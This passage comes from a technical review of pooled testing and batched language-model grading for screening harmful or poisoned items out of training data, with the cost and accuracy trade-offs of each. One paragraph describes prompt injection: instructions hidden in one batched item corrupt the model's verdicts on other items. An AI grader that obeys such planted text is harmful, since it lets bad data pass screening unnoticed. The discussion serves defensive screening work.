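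Dorfman's procedure was the faster of the two pooled methods up to a prevalence of 3%, and overlapping pools with counts were faster at 10%. On one graphics card, testing a million images individually took 5,899 seconds. Overlapping pools took about 3,000 seconds at every prevalence, while Dorfman's procedure took 2,081 seconds at 0.1%, 2,925 at 3% and 4,315 at 10%. At 0.1%, overlapping pools therefore took about 44% longer than Dorfman's procedure, but they missed fewer of the rare items.

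Ghosh and colleagues tuned the decoders separately for each prevalence, on validation sets where they knew the prevalence. Someone screening real data would have to estimate it first. The team also checked whether the network counts bad images or the guns in them. In 100 pools with a single bad image that showed two firearms, the network correctly reported one bad image 97 times and reported two the other three times.

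A much simpler way to save computation is to shrink the images and test each one individually. When Ghosh and colleagues shrank images to a quarter of their pixels, the classifier flagged more clean images than their decoders did on pools of full-sized images.

### Looking for kinds of bad item that nobody foresaw

All these classifiers are trained on examples of the kind of image they detect. Ghosh and colleagues also built a version for bad images of unknown kinds. It detects outliers, here meaning images outside the one permitted topic, such as a baseball picture in a tennis forum.

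The method works as follows:

1. Train the counting network on pools that mix on-topic images with off-topic images of known kinds.
2. Take the features just before the network's last layer for many pools that contain only on-topic images, and fit a probability distribution to them.
3. Give each new pool an anomaly score, which is high if its features are improbable under that distribution.
4. Convert the score into a number of outliers, by comparison with the scores of validation pools in which that number is known.

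The rest of the procedure is the same as before, with either overlapping pools or Dorfman's two rounds. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method with cars and with firearms as the permitted topic. The off-topic test images came from about 180 other categories, none of which were in the network's training data.

The method worked, but less well than the search for a known kind of image. It wrongly flagged 11% of clean pools, compared with 2% for the classifier. It also often miscounted the outliers in pools that had two or more. The overlapping pools with counts had higher sensitivity than Dorfman's procedure at prevalences up to 1%, but Dorfman's procedure did better at higher prevalences.

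The extra false flags reduced the savings. For 100,000 images in the car task, individual testing took about 435 seconds and the overlapping pools took about 303. Dorfman's procedure took 254 seconds at a prevalence of 0.1%, but at 10% it took 466 seconds, longer than individual testing.

A more basic limitation for training data is that this approach needs a narrow definition of normal, such as "a picture of a car", and a web corpus covers all kinds of subjects. It might suit a fine-tuning dataset on a single task, but even there it would do little against poison that looks like ordinary data, because such poison isn't an outlier.

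### Versions that merge text

Liang and Zou suggested future work on text, but nobody appears to have published a version of their test that merges texts and returns one verdict for the pool. The two image studies are still the ones Aldridge and colleagues describe for detecting objects and outliers with neural networks. The newer work by Grampurohit and colleagues deals only with decoding simulated counts.

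Researchers have also merged texts for a different purpose, using a technique called multiplexing. A multiplexed model combines several inputs, processes them together and then separates the result into one label per input. Unlike group testing, multiplexing requires no retests, but it shows that a language model can process several texts in one pass.

An early example is *DataMUX*, which Murahari and colleagues introduced in 2022. *ConcatPlexer* (2023) explains that DataMUX applies a different transformation to each text and then averages the texts position by position, combining all the first words, then all the second words, and so on. The transformations let the last part of the model separate the texts again. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, merging 20 inputs made the model up to 11 times as fast and lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points.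 With 40 inputs, it was up to 18 times as fast and lost less than four points. *MUX-PLMs* (2023) describes language models that learn to handle merged inputs during pretraining. They ran two to five times as fast, with a loss of 1% to 4%.

These methods require training the whole model. *RevMUX* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead leaves the language model unchanged and trains only small added parts that merge and separate the texts. As in feature merging for images, each text goes through some early layers on its own. With BERT, a small language model from 2018, doing half of the layers' work separately for each text reduced the speed-up from 2.07 times to 1.54 times but helped to preserve accuracy.

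The loss in accuracy grew with the size of the model. Xu and colleagues merged pairs of texts in three sizes of the T5 model. Average accuracy over four tasks fell from 82.2% to 79.4% in the smallest model and from 91.9% to 82.6% in the largest, while both ran about 1.4 times as fast. The largest model with merging was barely more accurate than the smallest without it, so someone who wanted to save computing could have used the smallest model on every text instead.

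Accuracy for Llama3-8B, a larger and more recent model, rose from 78.2% to 86.4% with merged pairs. But the merged model's added parts were trained on each task, while the unmerged model had only a written prompt, so the comparison does not show that merging itself is harmless.

*Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) combines inputs before a network on one device passes its results to a network on another, and lists text analysis as a possible use. *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) applies a similar idea to a type of machine learning that represents data as very long vectors.

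The accuracy figures for multiplexing are a poor guide to its value for screening, because the tasks did not involve rare items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. So a loss of two points in overall accuracy could mean a few more false flags or a model that misses most of the bad texts. To find out, one could mix several hundred known bad texts into a large clean collection, merge the texts at the planned pool size, and count how many of the bad texts the classifier still flags.

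## Grading several texts in one prompt

In a prompt batch, unlike in a merged pool, the language model still has to process every text in full. Batching only avoids repeating the instructions that the texts share.

Researchers have tested prompt batches mostly on social-media posts, student answers and research abstracts, and apparently never on a training corpus.

### What a batch saves

Suppose the instructions, which define a harmful category and give a few examples, take 800 tokens. Grading a 40-token comment on its own then takes 840 input tokens. In a batch of 25, each comment's share of the instructions is 32 tokens, so the input per comment falls to 72 tokens, a 91% reduction. For 2,000-token documents, the same batch size reduces the input per document from 2,800 tokens to 2,032, a reduction of only 27%.

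Prefix caching saves most of the same cost while grading each text in its own prompt. A model's intermediate results for the opening of a prompt don't depend on what follows, so a provider can store the results for a shared opening, or prefix, and reuse them for every prompt that begins the same way. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a formula for the cost per item. With *S* tokens of instructions, *L* tokens per item and cached tokens at a fraction *c* of the normal price, an item graded alone costs as much as *cS* + *L* normal tokens. In a batch of *k* items without caching, each item costs as much as *S*/*k* + *L* normal tokens.

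According to Xie and Alanwar, Anthropic charges at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, as does OpenAI for its models from GPT-5.6 onwards. The table applies that price to the example. It leaves out the cost of the model's output and the one-time cost of storing the prefix.

| Input cost per item, in full-price tokens | 40-token comment | 2,000-token document |
|---|---:|---:|
| One item per prompt | 840 | 2,800 |
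| One item per prompt, cached instructions | 120 | 2,080 |
| Batch of 25 | 72 | 2,032 |
| Batch of 25, cached instructions | 43 | 2,003 |

For long documents, batching saves only 2% to 4% more than grading one item at a time with cached instructions. The percentage is larger for short comments, but the dollar amounts are small. At $1 per million input tokens, a million comments would cost $840 to grade one at a time without caching, $120 with caching and $72 in batches.

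Caching requires all the shared text, including the question the model has to answer, to come before the item. This prefix must also meet a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. A prefix of 800 tokens may therefore be too short, but the screener can lengthen the instructions with more examples. Even with a 4,096-token prefix, each comment would cost only as much as about 450 uncached tokens. People who run a model on their own hardware can reuse prefixes of any length with almost no extra computation, so grading single items with a cache takes less computation than grading batches without one.

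Batching reduces token use more than it reduces running time. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran five models on a laptop, first with one item per prompt and then with ten. The median speed-up was between 1.23 and 1.86 times, depending on the model.

Providers also sell a "batch" service that processes a large set of requests together at a discount. Unlike grading several texts in one prompt, this service keeps each item in its own prompt, so other items can't affect its verdict.

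### Accuracy in larger batches

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested how much batching reduces accuracy. They used 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained research assistants had already labelled. Eight commercial models labelled each tweet for relevance, topic, stance on a US law about online platforms, and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. The researchers tried nine batch sizes, from 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt.

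Six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when they graded tweets in batches of 100 instead of one at a time, while token costs fell by more than 80%. In larger batches, the loss depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points. Google's and Alibaba's models lost three to four points in batches of 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because many of their answers were unreadable.

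In other tests, accuracy also held up over a range of batch sizes, but the range varied with the task. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, a 2026 study of three Qwen3 models, accuracy was stable below about 16 items per prompt for sorting news stories and below about eight for mathematical word problems, then fell sharply. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were often slightly better with several texts per prompt than with one. Single texts gave the best accuracy in fewer than half of the prompt designs, but performance declined at 1,000 texts per prompt.

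Pipal and colleagues also asked for several labels per tweet in the same prompt. With up to ten labels, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of the single-label result for every model except GPT-5-nano. For long documents, this could save far more computation than batching does, because a screener looking for ten kinds of harm could have the model read each document once instead of ten times.

These results are a limited guide to screening. The tweets were short and in English. Because 59% of those labelled for relevance were relevant, the test provides little evidence about finding one bad item in a thousand. The researchers also shuffled the tweets only once and kept that order throughout, so they could measure how batch size affected accuracy, but not whether a tweet would get a different label in another batch of the same size.

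### Verdicts that change with the batch

Xie and Alanwar measured this. In one of their examples, a student correctly answered that an organism's best conditions lie within its range of tolerance. A small model, Qwen3-4B, marked the answer correct when it graded it alone. It marked the same answer partly correct in two random batches and correct in a third.

The main experiment used five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. They graded social-media comments for harm on a five-level scale, short science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and customer reviews by number of stars. For each task, the models graded the same 2,000 items one at a time and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. Xie and Alanwar turned each grade into a yes-or-no decision. For harm, "yes" meant at least an insult or harassment aimed at a person.

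Placing texts in new random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on the harm and short-answer tasks. To measure how much of this was ordinary instability, the researchers also made trivial changes that left the batches intact. They renamed the labels numbering the items, reworded the instructions, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel, which slightly alters numerical rounding. The most disruptive of these changed 4.2–8.4% of decisions. New batches exceeded that by at least 6.5 percentage points for every model on both tasks.

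Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were steadier but had the same problem. New batches changed 6–15% of their decisions, which was 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than the most disruptive trivial change did.

Batching hardly changed agreement with human labels. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher grade than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. For the four larger models, AUROC on harm rose by 0.011 to 0.057, largely because they had given many comments the same grade when grading them one at a time.

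### Why accuracy hides the changes

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its decisions on individual items change, because it can make different errors each time. For a yes-or-no decision, two gradings of an item differ only when exactly one is wrong. Suppose a model grades the same 1,000 comments twice, in different batches, and makes 250 errors each time, for an accuracy of 75%. If 180 of the errors fall on the same comments, each grading also has 70 errors that the other doesn't, so the decision changes on 140 comments, or 14%.

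The two studies' findings therefore do not conflict. Pipal and colleagues' models may have changed many individual labels without losing accuracy. Their models may also be more stable than the ones Xie and Alanwar tested, which were smaller and did not include current commercial models.

Such changes may be harmless in research that needs only the share of tweets on each topic, if the errors cancel out, but a screener keeps or deletes particular items. Frohmann and colleagues show the same problem in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), where language models scored several passages in one prompt and a cut-off determined which to keep. Five models ranked passages almost equally well, but when the researchers reordered the passages, the sets kept before and after overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical. No change to the prompt solved this, but extra training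 that penalised models for scoring the same passage differently in different orders reduced it.

Xie and Alanwar explain the size of the effect with a statistical model. Each item has a hidden score, the batch shifts it a little, and the decision is "yes" if the shifted score exceeds a cut-off. A small shift is therefore enough to change the decision for items near the cut-off. If the cut-off is in the middle of the scores, batch effects that account for 1% of the variation in scores change 4.5% of decisions, and effects that account for 10% change 14.4%. AUROC falls only in proportion to the variation that the batch adds.

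The consequences could be worse for rare items. Suppose the batch accounts for 10% of the variation, which is within the range that Xie and Alanwar estimated for harm and short answers, and the cut-off is so high that the model flags only 0.1% of items. Under the same statistical model, about 56% of the flagged items would lose their flags in a new set of batches. The overall rate of changed decisions would still look negligible, at about 0.1%. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the experiment flagged between 31% and 61% of items. Bad items that score well above the cut-off would also be much more likely to keep their flags.

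### Order, position and neighbours

The verdict on an item can depend on the other items in its batch, their order, and the item's own position. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by changing some factors and keeping the others fixed. The table shows how often decisions changed, averaged over the five smaller models and the harm and short-answer tasks.

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---:|
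| Prompts run one at a time instead of in parallel | 1.1% |
| Item labels renamed | 3.9% |
| Instructions reworded | 5.7% |
| Order of the other items | 10.8% |
| The other items and their order, same position | 13.1% |
| Order of the whole batch, same items | 13.6% |
| Everything (a new random batch) | 14.8% |
| No batch (the item graded alone) | 16.1% |

Shuffling the same 25 items changes almost as many decisions as drawing a new batch, so most of the changes come from the order of the items. Xie and Alanwar later tested nine orders of every batch and estimated that the choice of neighbours itself accounted for 11–22% of the differences in hidden scores between batches.

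The order matters because a model writes its verdicts one after another. When it grades the twelfth item, its input includes 24 other texts and its first 11 verdicts. The researchers edited this input just before the model wrote a verdict. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%. Reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions at the first position and about 10–12% at the other positions tested, which fits this account because no verdicts come before the first position.

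Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those made when items were graded alone, compared with 12–23% with 50 items per prompt. The model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to which items need rechecking. When the same items were graded in two random batches, decisions changed for 14–38% of those the model was unsure about when it graded them alone, and for 6–21% of those it was sure about.

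Grouping related items can save retests in Dorfman's procedure, but it saves none here because every item gets its own verdict. Grouping can also change the verdicts. In an earlier experiment on Chinese social-media comments, Xie and Alanwar gave a commercial moderation model 16 comments per request. Grouping the comments by topic instead of keeping their original order changed 6.7% of decisions in one dataset and 8.7% in another.

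### Batches that shift the number of flags

Batching can also make a model stricter or more lenient overall. On the harm task, Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it graded them one at a time but 31% in batches, and Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. The share fell by 9 to 17 percentage points for three of the four larger models. But it rose from 58% to 60% for Qwen3-4B and stayed at 48% for GLM-4.

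AUROC does not reflect such a shift because it depends only on how the model ranks the items. Gemma-4's AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.835 while its flags fell by more than a third. A screener who chose the cut-off on single items and then switched to batches could therefore lose many flags without seeing a drop in AUROC.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, compared screening studies one at a time with screening them in batches of 20. The models classified studies by title and abstract as relevant or not to each of five literature reviews, where between 2.9% and 53% of the candidates were relevant. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

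Batching made Llama accept 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points more studies in the four reviews where relevant studies were a minority, and 25 points fewer in the balanced review. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may shift towards accepting a middling share of each batch, but they can't establish this with only one balanced review. GPT-5-mini showed no consistent pattern in the other four reviews. Including the true prevalence in the prompt did not correct the shift, and in batches it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions.

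In one review, 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant. Batching led Llama to accept 101 studies it had rejected when grading one at a time, and 29 of these were relevant. Llama also rejected 13 relevant studies it had previously accepted. Overall, it found 16 more relevant studies but produced 72 more false positives. That could be worthwhile for a screen with careful retesting. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, a million items would contain only 1,000 bad ones, and a similar rise in the false positive rate would add more than 35,000 flags.

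### Voting over orders and batches

A common remedy for unstable verdicts is to grade each item several times and take the majority. Xie and Alanwar tested this with the five smaller models by grading every batch in nine random orders and comparing the majority verdicts for the same items in two different sets of batches. Taking the majority over five orders left 60–69% of the verdict changes seen with a single order, and taking it over nine left 52–60%.

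Voting reduces the changes slowly for two reasons. Reordering a batch leaves the same items in it, so the effect of the neighbours remains. Even without that effect, the changes would fall only roughly with the square root of the number of votes, and somewhat more slowly than that because a majority vote ignores how far each score is from the cut-off.

Grading each item in several different batches also averages out the effect of its neighbours, but the majority decision over 15 random batches still differed from the decision on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch. Adjusting the cut-off so that batches produced as many flags as single items removed about half of the remaining difference for Gemma-4 and Granite on harm, but less in the other cases.

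The single-item decision may be wrong. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the 15-batch majority agreed with the human label on more than half of the disputed items. But a majority vote requires grading each item several times. For the 40-token comments, nine orders would take 648 input tokens per item and 15 batches would take 1,080, while grading each comment alone takes 840 without a cache and 120 with one.

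### Answers the screener cannot use

Sometimes a model returns no usable verdict. It may produce 24 verdicts for 25 items, use a category it wasn't given, or break the format the screener's software requires. Hilbig measured how often this happens on 34 political science tasks. With one item per prompt, 95 of 147,825 answers were unusable, or 0.064%.

With ten items per prompt, most of the 170 combinations of five open-weight models and 34 tasks remained reliable, but seven had failure rates above 5%. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of items when it sorted Mexican information requests by topic, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 51% of items in a task on types of protest. Hilbig also tried a commercial model, GPT-5.5, on ten of the tasks, and it failed on 68% of the items in a protest task. In batches of 20, it failed on 16% of tweets in a test for incivility, a task much closer to harm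 screening.

Average scores can hide these failures. Hilbig's main scores count only usable answers, and by that measure the average change from batching was small for every open-weight model. In a screen, software that treats a missing verdict as "clean" would let ungraded items into the training data, so items without a valid verdict should be regraded individually.

Batching also creates a security risk, because a poisoned document could keep both itself and the rest of its batch from being flagged. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Yue and Yao in which instructions hidden in one item corrupted the model's answers about other items in the same prompt. Grading items separately confines such an attack to the item that contains it.

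### Asking only whether any item is bad

A screener could instead ask the model only whether the batch contains any bad item. If the model answered yes, the screener would retest each text in the batch, as in Dorfman's procedure. Nobody appears to have published a test of this question on harmful text.

The nearest evidence is in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* by Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025). They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists had 600 to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and in the main experiments 5% to 50% of the text was harmful. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

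The models missed more harmful sentences in these lists than when they judged the same sentences one at a time. Sensitivity fell as the lists grew longer and as harmful sentences became rarer. The models generally detected harm more reliably near the beginning of a list, and found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. But they flagged far too many sentences when they judged them one at a time. Llama-3, for example, flagged 37% of the comments in a dataset where 11% were toxic. In lists, the share it flagged was closer to the true share, though it often picked the wrong sentences.

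This gives little reason to expect a yes-or-no question to work well when one item in a thousand is bad. The models are old and small, and newer ones may do better, but the lists contained far more harm than a typical batch from such a dataset. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 97.5% of random batches of 25 would be entirely clean, so the screener would mainly need to know how often the model answers "yes" to a clean batch.

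A single answer for the whole batch also can't save much, because it shortens only the output. Asking for the item numbers of the bad texts shortens the output almost as much, since the list is empty for most batches, and it also identifies the suspects. With either format, the screener can't tell whether the model judged an item clean or skipped it.

### When to use a batch

Long documents don't need batches. Cached instructions provide nearly all of the saving, and each document gets a verdict of its own.

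Short items in an ambiguous category, such as harassment or veiled threats, are also better graded one per prompt, with the instructions cached where possible. Xie and Alanwar recommend this, and it costs only modestly more than batching. Those who run their own models can instead batch the items and block the model's access to the others while it processes and grades each one. The items then share only the instructions, provided that an item's label and position don't affect its verdict.

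Grading short items in batches is reasonable when the category is clear, as star ratings were in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. The models agreed closely with the customers' own ratings, and grading a review in a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions on whether it had at least four stars. But the exact rating changed for 16–21% of reviews, so a category may be clear at one cut-off and ambiguous at another.

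A pilot can show whether a category is clear enough to grade in batches. The screener grades each item in a sample alone and in two random sets of batches, counts the decisions that change, and compares that count with the number that change when only the item labels are renamed. None of this requires people to grade the texts. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 2,000 items would contain only about two bad ones, so the screener should add known bad items, no more than one to a batch, and count separately how many of those are flagged alone but not in a batch.

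If the pilot supports batches, sizes of about 25 give most of the saving. In the comment example, going from 25 to 100 items reduces the input only from 72 tokens per comment to 48. The screener can grade the flagged items again one at a time, which removes some false flags but cannot recover bad items missed in the first pass. The first-pass cut-off should therefore be low, and the screener should choose it from batched verdicts, since a cut-off that works for single items may miss far more bad items in a batch.

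## Judging what a flagged pool says about its members

A screener needs two probabilities to interpret a pooled test. The first is the chance that the test flags a pool with a single bad item, which determines how much the screen misses. The second is the chance that a given member of a flagged pool is bad, which determines what to do with the members. Both depend on the rule that turns the members into one pool score.

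### Averaging the scores

Suppose a classifier gives each item a score, and the scores of clean items vary with a standard deviation of 1. A bad item scores *d* higher than a clean one, on average. In a pool of *k* items with one bad member, the average rises by only *d*/*k*. The random variation of the average also shrinks, but more slowly. If the scores vary independently, its standard deviation is 1/√*k*. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the shift is therefore

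(*d*/*k*) / (1/√*k*) = *d*/√*k*.

A bad item that scores four standard deviations above the mean for clean items raises the average of a pool of four by two standard deviations of clean pool averages, and that of a pool of 16 by one. About one in six clean pools of 16 has an average at least that high by chance.

The loss is worse if the members resemble each other. For instance, posts from one medical forum may all score a little high, and the averages of such pools vary by more than 1/√*k*. A correlation of 0.1 between members' scores reduces the shift in a pool of 16 from 1 standard deviation to about 0.6.

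### Taking the highest score

The screener can instead give the pool the score of its highest-scoring member. A bad item then keeps its full shift at any pool size, but every clean member adds a chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rate for single items is *f*, the rate for clean pools of *k* items is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. A rate of 0.5% for single items becomes 7.7% for pools of 16.

The screener can raise the cut-off to bring the rate back to 0.5%, but will then miss more bad items. The table compares the two rules for one bad item with *d* = 4, assuming independent scores that follow a bell curve. In the two middle columns, the false positive rate for pools is fixed at 0.5%.

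| Pool size | Bad pools flagged, average | Bad pools flagged, highest score | Clean pools flagged if the highest-score cut-off stays the same |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 28% | 84% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 6% | 72% | 7.7% |
| 32 | 3% | 66% | 14.8% |

When a pool contains only one bad item, the highest score is clearly the better rule. But it requires scoring every item, so it saves no classifier runs, and it also shows which member caused the flag. A screener who can act on single items therefore has little reason to pool them. The rule is more useful when the members belong together, like the words of a document or the posts of an account under review. The feature merging in the firearm tests applied a similar rule inside the network.

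In the most direct measurement, the pool is a prompt and the items are its tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested activation probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally for each token. The team trained the probes and set their cut-offs on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request sat before, after or among large amounts of ordinary computer code.

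| Rule for combining tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Clean long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of simple probe, trained the same way, so the difference in their results comes mainly from the rule. The average missed nearly every long attack, while the highest moving average found nearly all of them but flagged 27 times as many clean prompts. The ten-token rule had the best balance, although it also used a more elaborate probe. A probe trained on long prompts did about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of clean long prompts, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

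### When each rule works best

The average score detects bad pools better than the highest score when many members are slightly suspicious. Suppose all 16 posts in a pool come from an abusive account and each scores only one standard deviation above normal. The average shifts by four of its own standard deviations, so at a false positive rate of 0.5%, a test on the average flags 92% of such pools. A test on the highest score flags only 12%, because no single post stands out. If four of the 16 posts are bad and each scores two standard deviations above normal, both tests flag about 28% of pools.

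How well the highest score works as a test depends on how many items carry a signal. In statistical theory, the dividing line is about the square root of the number of items, which is four for a pool of 16. When fewer items carry a signal, the highest score is close to the best possible test in very large collections, according to *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020). When more do, it can be nearly useless, as simulations with a million items in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) show. A screener who doesn't know which case applies can combine the highest score with a test that adds up the squared scores. *Optimality of the max test* reports that this combination performs well in simulations of both cases.

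The mean of the top few scores is a compromise that suits pools with a handful of bad items. Consider three pools of 16 posts in which ordinary posts score 0.05:

| Pool | Average | Highest score | Mean of top three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One harmless post scores 0.9 by mistake | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Three abusive posts score 0.8 each | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One abusive post scores 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

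Scoring a pool by its highest score ranks the mistake above the three abusive posts. Using the mean of the top three scores corrects this, but the mean can't separate a lone abusive post from a lone mistake, and it lowers the scores of both.

The softmax rule in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) takes a weighted average of the scores, with each score *x* weighted in proportion to e^(*x*/*φ*). A small *φ* gives almost all the weight to the highest score, and raising *φ* evens out the weights until the result is close to the plain average. The screener can tune *φ* on labelled pools.

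Experiments on single texts also show that the best rule depends on how widely the evidence is spread. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) looked for factual errors in language models' answers, where a few words may contain the whole error. Their method took the highest value of each feature across the tokens, and its gains over probes that read one fixed position were larger on long answers. They also show that averaging can dilute the training signal from the few informative tokens, so a classifier trained on averages may learn less from them.

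In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), taking the highest score across tokens worked best for detecting social and governance topics, but reading only the last token worked best for environmental ones. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the highest score did worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10. The probe had been trained only on last tokens, and its scores for other tokens were unreliable. Taking the highest score therefore requires a classifier that works well on every item it scores.

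### Dilution measured in laboratories

Medical researchers have measured how much pooling dilutes a positive sample. A PCR test for the coronavirus copies the virus's genetic material in cycles, each of which roughly doubles the amount, and records the cycle at which the material becomes detectable. According to the review *Test Groups, Not Individuals*, mixing one positive sample with *k* − 1 negative ones should delay detection by log₂ *k* cycles. *Pooling Nasopharyngeal Swab Specimens to Improve Testing Capacity for SARS-CoV-2* found an average delay of 1.85 cycles for pools of five, compared with 2.3 from the formula, and 3.4 cycles for pools of ten, compared with 3.3.

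Such a delay matters only for weak samples. Wang, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, tested 880 samples individually and in pools of eight. The tests they compared detected between 71.7% and 82.6% of the 46 pools with at least one positive sample. The laboratory's own test missed 13 of the 36 pools with exactly one positive sample, but none of the ten with two or more. The positive samples in all 13 missed pools were weak, needing more than 34 cycles to detect even when tested alone.

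In pools of four, the tests detected 82.9–100% of positives. The smaller pool size may not fully explain this result, because the team collected those samples in a different month and the positive ones were somewhat stronger.

The more reassuring reports rest on thin evidence. *Test Groups, Not Individuals* cites a miss rate of 10% for one positive sample in a pool of 32. This figure seems to come from the experiment that *A robust pooled testing approach to expand COVID-19 screening capacity* describes as finding the virus in nine of ten pools, a result compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. *Pooling Upper Respiratory Specimens for Rapid Mass Screening of COVID-19* criticises earlier studies for using relatively strong samples, and recommends choosing the pool size based on the range of strengths in the real population.

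These percentages don't carry over to classifiers. The amount of virus varies so much between patients that a strong sample is still easy to detect after a 32-fold dilution. A classifier score only ranges from 0 to 1, so one example can raise the average of a pool of 32 by at most about 0.03.

### Sensitivity that depends on the pool

Statistical models differ in how they treat dilution. *Evaluating Treatment Effects Using Group Testing with Retesting of Positive Groups* (Maung and Zheng, 2026) assumes no dilution, which it describes as reasonable for small and moderate pools. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing using Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design* (Cuturi, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) lets sensitivity and the false positive rate vary with pool size.

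Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021), in *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, make sensitivity depend on the average amount of virus in the pool, and therefore on the pool's size, the number of positive samples and how much virus each contains. They prove that when infections are rare, putting related people in the same pool increases the share of infections found, because a sample with a lot of virus can reveal a pool that also contains weaker positives. Grouping can also increase the number of tests, since more of the infected pools are detected and retested.

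The same reasoning applies to averaged classifier scores, where *m* equally bad items shift the average by *md*/√*k* standard deviations. Take the earlier example of 125 accounts with eight bad posts each, and suppose *d* = 4. In random pools of 32, most bad pools contain one bad post, which shifts the average by 0.7 standard deviations. If each account's posts stay together, the eight bad posts shift it by 5.7. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, this raises sensitivity from about 3% to more than 99%, if the scores are independent. Grouping only saved retests when the test was perfect, but in this example the screen would miss most bad pools without it.

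### From a flagged pool to its members

The formula for the share of correct flags also gives the probability that a flagged pool contains a bad item. The screener puts in the pooled test's sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, and replaces the item prevalence *p* with the pool prevalence *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given member of a flagged pool is bad is

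*sp* / (*sP* + *f*(1 − *P*)),

where the denominator is the share of all pools that the test flags.

These formulas assume that the test is equally sensitive to all bad pools, however many bad items they contain.

Suppose that the prevalence is 0.1%, the pools have 32 items, and the pooled test has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. For a million items, the expected numbers are:

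| | Pools | Flagged pools | Bad items in flagged pools | Clean items in flagged pools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pools with a bad item | 985 | 936 | 950 | 28,980 |
| Clean pools | 30,265 | 605 | 0 | 19,370 |
| All pools | 31,250 | 1,541 | 950 | 48,350 |

About 61% of the flagged pools contain a bad item, but each member of a flagged pool has only about a 2% chance of being bad, because most members of a bad pool are clean. That is still almost twenty times the 0.1% chance before the pool was flagged. For a member of an unflagged pool, the chance is about one in 19,000.

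A sensitivity of 95% is optimistic for averaged scores. With *d* = 4 and the same false positive rate of 2%, averaging would flag only about 9% of the pools with one bad item. About 13% of flagged pools would then contain a bad item, and each member of those flagged pools would have a 0.4% chance of being bad.

Clustering, which Landolfi and Lall found in Covid-19 samples, lowers the share of flagged pools that contain a bad item but raises the probability that a given member of a flagged pool is bad. If the 1,000 bad items fall into only 125 pools, eight to a pool, and sensitivity stays at 95%, the test flags 119 bad pools and about 622 clean ones. The share falls to 16% and the probability doubles to 4%.

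### Discarding the pool or retesting it

Discarding every flagged pool would remove 950 of the 1,000 bad items along with 48,350 clean ones, nearly 5% of the dataset. Retesting the members individually keeps most of the clean items. If the retest has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the pooled test's, it flags about 902 bad items and 484 clean ones. Discarding the pools removes 48 more bad items than retesting, but also removes about 1,000 more clean items for each additional bad one.

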